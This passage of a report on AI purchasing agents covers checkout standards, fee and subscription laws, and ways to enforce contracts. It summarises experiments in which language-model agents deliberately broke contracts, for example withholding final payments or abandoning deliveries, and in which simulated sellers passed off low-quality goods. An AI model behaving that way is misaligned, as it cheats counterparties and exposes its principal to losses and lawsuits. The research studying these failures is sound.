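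The same is true of ACP, where each delivery option in OpenAI's samples has an earliest and a latest arrival time. The samples also show why the check has to come last. Switching an order from standard to express delivery raises the total from $4.30 to $8.30. The seller calculates every amount and returns the complete order after each change, according to Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers*. A validator that checked only the $4.30 order would miss the increase.

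These standards are still changing. A FIDO Alliance working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for purchases by agents, starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and is asking for feedback. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would give the parties to a card payment a way to find out what the consumer authorised. That could help a bank spot a purchase outside the user's limits, but only if the user was able to state those limits.

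### Trading terms from a fixed menu

Large companies can often write the menu of terms themselves. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, Walmart's use of a chatbot from the software company Pactum. In a pilot in Canada that began in 2021, the chatbot approached 89 suppliers of goods that Walmart uses rather than resells, such as store equipment. It reached a deal with 64% of them, in 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

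The chatbot could trade price discounts and payment periods against terms that suppliers wanted, such as longer notice before Walmart ended a contract. Walmart's staff worked out the acceptable trades beforehand. This resembles a term sheet with permitted ranges, except that the buyer also controls which terms can be negotiated. A supplier could accept, refuse or choose among the options, but couldn't add a storage fee to the deal by mentioning one in the chat.

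This protection also makes it hard for the supplier to propose a trade that nobody at Walmart thought of. A supplier that would have given a large discount for deliveries in its quiet season needed Walmart to include delivery dates in the negotiable terms first.

The published savings also don't show the total cost of a deal. If money costs a buyer 10% a year, ten more days of credit are worth about 0.27% of the price, so longer payment terms can add noticeably to a 1.5% discount. But longer notice periods make it more expensive for Walmart to leave a bad supplier, and neither headline result includes that expense. The results come from an early system that followed prepared scenarios, so they are weak evidence about how a modern AI negotiator would handle a supplier that writes its own terms.

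A small manufacturer usually can't impose such a menu on its suppliers, but it can list the trades its own negotiator may offer and send any other proposal to a person.

### Laws on full prices

Consumer laws mainly address whether the buyer can see a term in time, and much less whether the term is good. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission's Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees took effect in May 2025. It requires a business that advertises a price for a covered product to show the total, including every compulsory fee, more prominently than most other pricing information. The total may leave out taxes and shipping, but the business must disclose those before the customer agrees to pay.

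The rule covers only tickets for live events and short-term lodging, such as hotel rooms and holiday rentals. It targets compulsory resort fees and fees revealed late in the purchase, like the one in the StubHub experiment. It doesn't cover a seller of printers, although the FTC's general ban on deceptive practices still applies. Some states go further. Since July 2024, California has required most consumer prices to include compulsory fees.

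The UK's rule is broader and applies across most consumer sectors. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a trader that invites consumers to buy a product at a stated price must include compulsory fees in that price. If the trader can't calculate a charge in advance, it must explain how it will calculate that charge. These provisions took effect in April 2025.

Such laws help an AI negotiator too, because a full price is easier to compare than a base price plus fees added at checkout. They don't limit the size of those fees. A hotel can charge $150 for a room and $50 for "amenities" as long as it advertises the $200 total. The laws also don't ensure that anyone correctly values a shorter warranty or a later delivery.

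### Laws on renewals and cancellation

US consumer protection for subscriptions is weaker than regulators intended. In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required businesses to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, shortly before its main requirements were due to take effect, because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of its costs and benefits.

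The ruling left in place the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which applies when a business sells online to consumers and treats their silence as consent to further charges. The business must disclose the important terms before it takes the customer's billing details, get the customer's informed consent to the charge, and provide a simple way to stop further charges. Many states also have automatic renewal laws, some of which require reminders.

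A seller that hid a consumer's $2,400 renewal in Annex C would probably violate this law. It is less clear what counts as informed consent when an AI agent ticks the box. An agent can receive a disclosure that its user never sees, so consumers are safest if they require the agent to tell them about any renewal before accepting it.

The UK's 2024 Act also has subscription rules that require clear information before the contract, reminders before certain renewals, cooling-off periods and a straightforward way to cancel. The government has delayed these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest, so anyone relying on them should first check that they apply to their contract.

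### Why business buyers get less help

Most of these protections are written for people who buy for personal use. The UK Act defines a consumer as an individual who acts mainly outside their business, and the US law on online renewals also refers to consumers. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, but a manufacturer that orders 1,000 parts can't count on a reminder, a cooling-off period or an easy exit from its support plan.

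A business relies on its contract and general commercial law for protection. A renewal clause on page 9 of the supplier's conditions will usually bind a company that agreed to them without reading them. A "Renewal: none" field in a signed term sheet gives a business protection that a consumer gets partly from consumer law.

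## Will the agreed deliveries and payments be kept?

Either side can break the promises in a signed term sheet. In E-Commerce Bench, the suppliers that sent short or faulty orders had made acceptable offers. Buyers break promises too, usually by not paying.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tests both deliveries and payments in a simulation called ContractSim. Two language models negotiate a catering contract in prose, and in a separate stage models carry out such contracts over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the supplier buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup in even-numbered weeks. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

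### Deals that were bad even if both sides kept them

In the experiment mentioned earlier, where code flagged about one in seven proposals, the models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. The final agreements had far fewer problems. The model that extracted their terms into fields did so correctly for all 159, so extraction errors don't explain the results that follow. All 159 were within the customer's budget, and only four contained an arithmetic error.

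Still, in 15.1% of the agreements, at least one side could have expected to do better with no deal, even if both sides kept their promises as well as they could.

Most of the trouble occurred in the simulations where supply was least predictable. The ingredients for a pizza cost $4 in the calmest simulations and an average of $6 in the most volatile ones, where the supplier paid for everything it ordered but received anywhere from half to all of it. With no ingredients in stock, it had to order enough for two pizzas to be sure of making one, at an average cost of $12. In one of the two volatile simulations, a pizza was worth only $12 to the customer. Leftover ingredients could go into the next delivery, but some spoiled. A contract there could lose money even if its prices were sensible, its totals were correct and its payment schedule was within budget.

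In that simulation, only three of the nine model pairings reached deals that, on average, benefited both sides. Seven did in the other volatile simulation, where the customer valued a pizza at $20, and all nine did in each of the four calmer simulations.

Even in the hardest case, a simple program found some good deals by starting with an ambitious offer and gradually conceding, using only its own side's private information. The models also left out clauses for things going wrong, such as a right to make up a missed dish the following week. They added such clauses when the researchers suggested it, but this made the contracts barely more likely to succeed.

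Suppliers made many more unusable proposals than customers did. Depending on the model, 96.5% to 99.3% of customers' proposals were complete, consistent and within budget, compared with 69.0% to 88.7% of suppliers'. This is probably because the customer's instructions stated its $200 budget and the supplier's did not. A supplier could therefore exceed the budget without making a mistake, and doing so did little more than waste a turn.

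### How often the models broke their contracts

For the second stage, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves so that a badly negotiated deal could not cause a breach. Both sides stood to gain from each contract. Each model played customer and supplier against a program that kept the contract until the model broke it, then permanently stopped keeping it. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first and what share of those breaches was deliberate.

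| Model | Breach as customer | Deliberate | Breach as supplier | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 41.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 28.9% | 50.0% |

For comparison, a program that acted as supplier and tried to fulfil every contract failed on 2.8% of them through bad luck. The shares of deliberate breaches are less certain than the breach rates, because Claude Opus 5.5 judged which breaches were deliberate by reading the models' reasoning. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as customer, 63 came with no usable reasoning.

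GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until it had received all the food, then withheld the last payment. This left it about $22 better off per contract than a customer that paid in full. Claude Opus 5 did something similar as supplier. In one case it delivered as promised at first, then stopped because the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients.

By contrast, about two-thirds of Gemini 3.6 Flash's breaches as a supplier were unintentional planning failures, such as running out of ingredients or cash. A larger stock or a less ambitious schedule would do more than a penalty to prevent these breaches.

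In the simulations with unpredictable supply, the models broke contracts at similar rates as the chance of being able to complete them rose from 55% to 95%. The setting seemed to matter more. The researchers changed the setting of one of these simulations from catering to hotel cleaning and to AI hosting, with larger sums but the same underlying numbers. Across both roles and all opponents, Claude Opus 5 was first to break 32.0% of the catering contracts, 43.8% of the cleaning contracts and 56.7% of the hosting contracts. A principal that tests an agent on one kind of purchase should therefore be careful about trusting it with another.

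These rates come from ContractSim, which has no courts, reputation or renegotiation. The two sides could not talk after signing, and the victim of a breach could only stop performing. The models' instructions were to maximise their own profit or value, with nothing about honouring the contract. A company that withheld the last payment on a $50,000 order would risk a lawsuit. ContractSim is a better guide when suing would cost more than the loss, as it may on a $200 order or one from an overseas supplier.

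Instructions greatly reduced breaches. The researchers tried telling the models to avoid breaking the contract and to plan ahead so that they would not have to, and warning them that a breach could cost them future contracts. With this kind of guidance, breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models also earned less. With both instructions, customers did about as well as the program that kept its promises, while suppliers did substantially worse.

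A principal should probably give its own agent such an instruction, since the principal is the one who gets sued. But it can't instruct the counterpart's agent, so it also needs to consider what the counterpart would gain from a breach.

### What payment dates do to each side's incentives

Suppose a supplier agrees to make three deliveries for a total of $100, and each delivery costs it $30. If both sides keep the contract, the supplier earns $10. Under an early schedule, the buyer pays $60 before the first delivery, $30 before the second and $10 after the third. Under a late schedule, the buyer pays $34 after the first delivery and $33 after each of the other two.

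The supplier gains by stopping whenever the payments still to come are smaller than the costs still to come.

| Supplier stops before | Remaining costs | Remaining payments, early schedule | Gain from stopping | Remaining payments, late schedule | Gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First delivery | $90 | $40 | $50 | $100 | −$10 |
| Second delivery | $60 | $10 | $50 | $66 | −$6 |
| Third delivery | $30 | $10 | $20 | $33 | −$3 |

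Under the early schedule, a supplier that skips the third delivery saves $30 and gives up $10, so it gains $20. It does even better by taking the first $60 and disappearing. The late schedule removes both temptations, because every delivery brings in more than it costs.

However, the late schedule tempts the buyer to keep the last $33. Once the third delivery has arrived, the buyer loses nothing by doing so, and the supplier's $10 profit becomes a $23 loss. The supplier also has to find $30 before it receives any money. Some suppliers can't, and others will charge for the wait.

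Smaller steps limit the loss if one side breaks the deal. If the supplier splits the same goods into ten deliveries and the buyer pays $10 after each, the buyer can never withhold more than $10. But ten deliveries need ten trips, and the extra freight may easily cost more than the protection is worth.

One of the catering contracts had a lopsided payment schedule. It promised five identical deliveries for $180, with payments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. After the fourth payment, the customer had paid $173 and received three deliveries. A supplier with no ingredients left would have had to spend at least $32 on the last two deliveries to collect the remaining $7. The researchers' software set the payments on the assumption that each side would perform as long as the other did, so it did not guard against such schedules. Some of the suppliers' breaches may therefore be due as much to these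 schedules as to the models.

Early payment was risky even for a careful customer. The researchers also tested a supplier that never delivered anything. It collected $56.30 on average before the program playing the customer stopped paying, while a supplier that tried to honor the contract earned $49.00 after costs. Claude Opus 5 was slower to stop paying when it played the customer. It made on average 22% of the payments that fell due after the supplier had broken the contract, and it finished about $16 worse off than the program. A validator could prevent this by blocking each payment until the buyer's warehouse has recorded the previous delivery.

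### When future business is enough

A supplier that hopes for another order has a reason to finish this one. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* works out how strong that reason must be. Let R be what one side earns when both keep a contract, T what it earns by breaking the contract while the other side keeps it, and P what it earns when both break it. Suppose that a dollar from the next contract is worth δ dollars today, where δ is below 1 and falls if further business is unlikely. If one breach ends all cooperation, keeping every contract is worth R/(1 − δ), and breaking this one is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

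δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Under the early schedule, R is $10 for the supplier, T is $60 and P is zero, so the supplier keeps its promises only if δ is at least 0.83. Under the late schedule, the risk is that the buyer breaks its promises. If each delivery is worth $40 to the buyer, its R is $20, T is $53 and P is zero, so δ must be at least 0.62. Both schedules therefore depend on future business, but the late one depends on it less.

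The formula assumes that the two sides expect to keep trading indefinitely and that each always notices a breach. It gives no protection on an order that both know will be their last, and little against a supplier that can start again under a new name.

### Escrow

Escrow removes the temptation on both sides by having a third party hold the money. The buyer in the example deposits $100 at the start, and the third party releases $34, $33 and $33 as each delivery passes a check. The supplier doesn't get the last $33 if it skips the third delivery, and the buyer can't keep that money after receiving the goods.

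*Quantifying Trust* (2026) sets out the steps for AI agents:

1. The buyer's side locks the fee in escrow before the work starts.
2. The agent doing the work submits evidence that it has finished.
3. An evaluator compares the evidence with the criteria in a structured agreement.
4. If the evidence passes, the agent gets the fee. Otherwise, the money goes back to the buyer.

Many payments between agents don't work this way yet. *TessPay* (2026) points out that x402, Coinbase's method for paying for individual online requests, takes payment before returning the result. That works for a data lookup that costs a few cents, but works poorly for expensive work that the buyer needs to check.

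Escrow has three main drawbacks: it ties up the buyer's money from the start, still leaves the supplier to pay for the first delivery itself, and adds fees. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an escrow in the Agent Commerce Protocol (not the similarly named checkout standard used by ChatGPT) that deducts platform and evaluator fees before it pays the supplier. If such fees came to 3% in the example, they would take $3 of the supplier's $10 profit, and the supplier would probably raise its price.

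The third drawback is that both sides now depend on the evaluator. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in purchases by AI agents, warns that a supplier could bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. A corrupt evaluator can approve worthless goods or reject good ones, so neither side should choose it alone. A total-cost validator should also count the evaluator's fee.

A contract written as a program still needs an evaluator. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies agreements between AI agents in forms ranging from ordinary language to formal terms, and notes that software can evaluate a contract written as code by running it. Such code could release $33 once a delivery is confirmed, but somebody still has to check the goods.

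### Inspection

An inspection helps only if it happens while someone can still withhold payment. A buyer that pays in advance and then finds the delivery short has good evidence for a complaint but no easy way to get its money back.

Counting the goods takes little work and catches short deliveries. Finding faulty goods takes more work, but the buyer can test a random sample. If 10% of a large batch is faulty, a sample of 20 items will include at least one faulty item about 88% of the time. At $5 a test, that costs $100, which is reasonable for a $50,000 order but far too much for a $200 one. If only 1% of the batch is faulty, a sample of the same size will include a faulty item about 18% of the time. Tests on arrival also won't reliably identify a part that will wear out in its fourth month.

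Whoever inspects a delivery may also have a reason to lie. A buyer that wants to keep the last $33 can claim that the third delivery was faulty, so the contract should state what counts as a fault, how to test for it and how many days the buyer has to object. If the buyer doesn't object in time, the payment should go through automatically. An independent inspector is safer but costs more.

### Retained payments

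Some faults appear only after the inspection period, so buyers sometimes withhold part of the payment for months after delivery. This gives the supplier a reason to do good work and return to fix mistakes.

The amount to retain is hard to choose because a sum large enough to deter the supplier from cheating also tempts the buyer to keep it unfairly. Suppose the supplier in the example could save $8 by using poor materials that fail within six months. If the buyer retains $5, the supplier still gains $3 by using them. If the buyer retains $15, the supplier would lose more than it saves, but a dishonest buyer can keep the $15 even if the materials are good, turning the supplier's $10 profit into a $5 loss.

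Retained money is at risk even when the buyer is honest, because the buyer may go bankrupt. The UK government's *Late payment consultation* (2026) announced a plan to ban retained payments in construction contracts, to prevent losses from insolvency, late payment and non-payment. Fenwick Elliott's *Retentions to be banned* describes an earlier proposal, close to escrow, that would have let buyers retain money if they protected it, for example in a separate bank account.

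A ban shifts some of the risk back to the buyer. Law360 UK's *Retentions Ban Leaves Construction Facing A Risk Gap* reports lawyers' warnings that developers may struggle to get the same protection from letters of credit or performance bonds, which are promises by a bank or insurer to pay. The supplier normally has to buy this promise, and the buyer has to make a claim instead of keeping money it already holds.

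The UK government also wants to make it harder to withhold ordinary payments. It plans to cap payment terms at 60 days in many contracts, set a deadline for disputing invoices, and give every supplier a right to interest at 8% above the Bank of England's base rate. None of this was law in late September, when *UK late-payment bill would cap terms and strengthen suppliers' rights* (Salvador, 2026) described the bill's progress. Interest would do little for the supplier in the example, because the extra 8% on a $33 payment that arrives 90 days late comes to 65 cents. The deadline for disputes could matter more, because a buyer could no longer invent a fault months later without owing compensation.

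### Warranties backed by the seller's money

The seller can put up money too. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, an older model. Each run lasted ten rounds. A high-quality product cost the seller $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

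An honest sale of a high-quality product earned the seller $4. Passing off a low-quality product as a high-quality one earned the seller $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. In one version of the market, buyers could only leave ratings. In the other, a seller could also stake $8 on its claim of high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and received the stake if the claim was false.

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a seller that lies about a staked product expects to earn $(6 − 8p). When p is above one quarter, this is less than the $4 an honest seller earns, so buyers don't have to challenge every false claim to make honesty more profitable.

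| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deceptive sales fell from about 13% of the total to 3%. Both sides also gained, mainly because sellers made many more high-quality products.

The totals suggest that no seller ever lost a stake. In the market with stakes, an average run had 364.6 honest high-quality sales, 83.0 honest low-quality sales and 14.0 deceptive ones. At a profit of $4, $1 and $6 each, these add up to exactly the profit that Lei and colleagues report, with no $8 penalties deducted. The buyers' gain also matches. Unless the totals leave out penalties, either the sellers that lied did so on products without a stake, or the buyers that were cheated never made a successful challenge. In the first case, buyers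 were still paying the full price for claims that no seller had backed with a stake. A buyer's validator could prevent such purchases by rejecting any offer that lacks one.

In three further tests, the researchers posted bad news to the sellers, and stakes were less effective in one of them. Deceptive sales averaged 7.4 per run with ratings only and zero with stakes after news of higher platform fees, and 9.6 and 1.0 after news of an urgent debt. But after news of a price war, they averaged 9.8 and 8.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only five runs of each version.

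The market also made stakes look easier to use than they would be in practice. Buyers learned the true quality of every product at once, every challenge was decided correctly, and an honest seller always got its stake back. A real stake needs an evaluator and a deadline, just as escrow does, and it ties up the seller's money. If the seller's capital costs 10% a year, a $50,000 stake held for 30 days costs it about $411. In the example with three deliveries, the stake would have to exceed $50 to stop a supplier on the early schedule from leaving with the first payment, but a supplier that needs $60 in advance to buy materials is unlikely to have $50 to spare.
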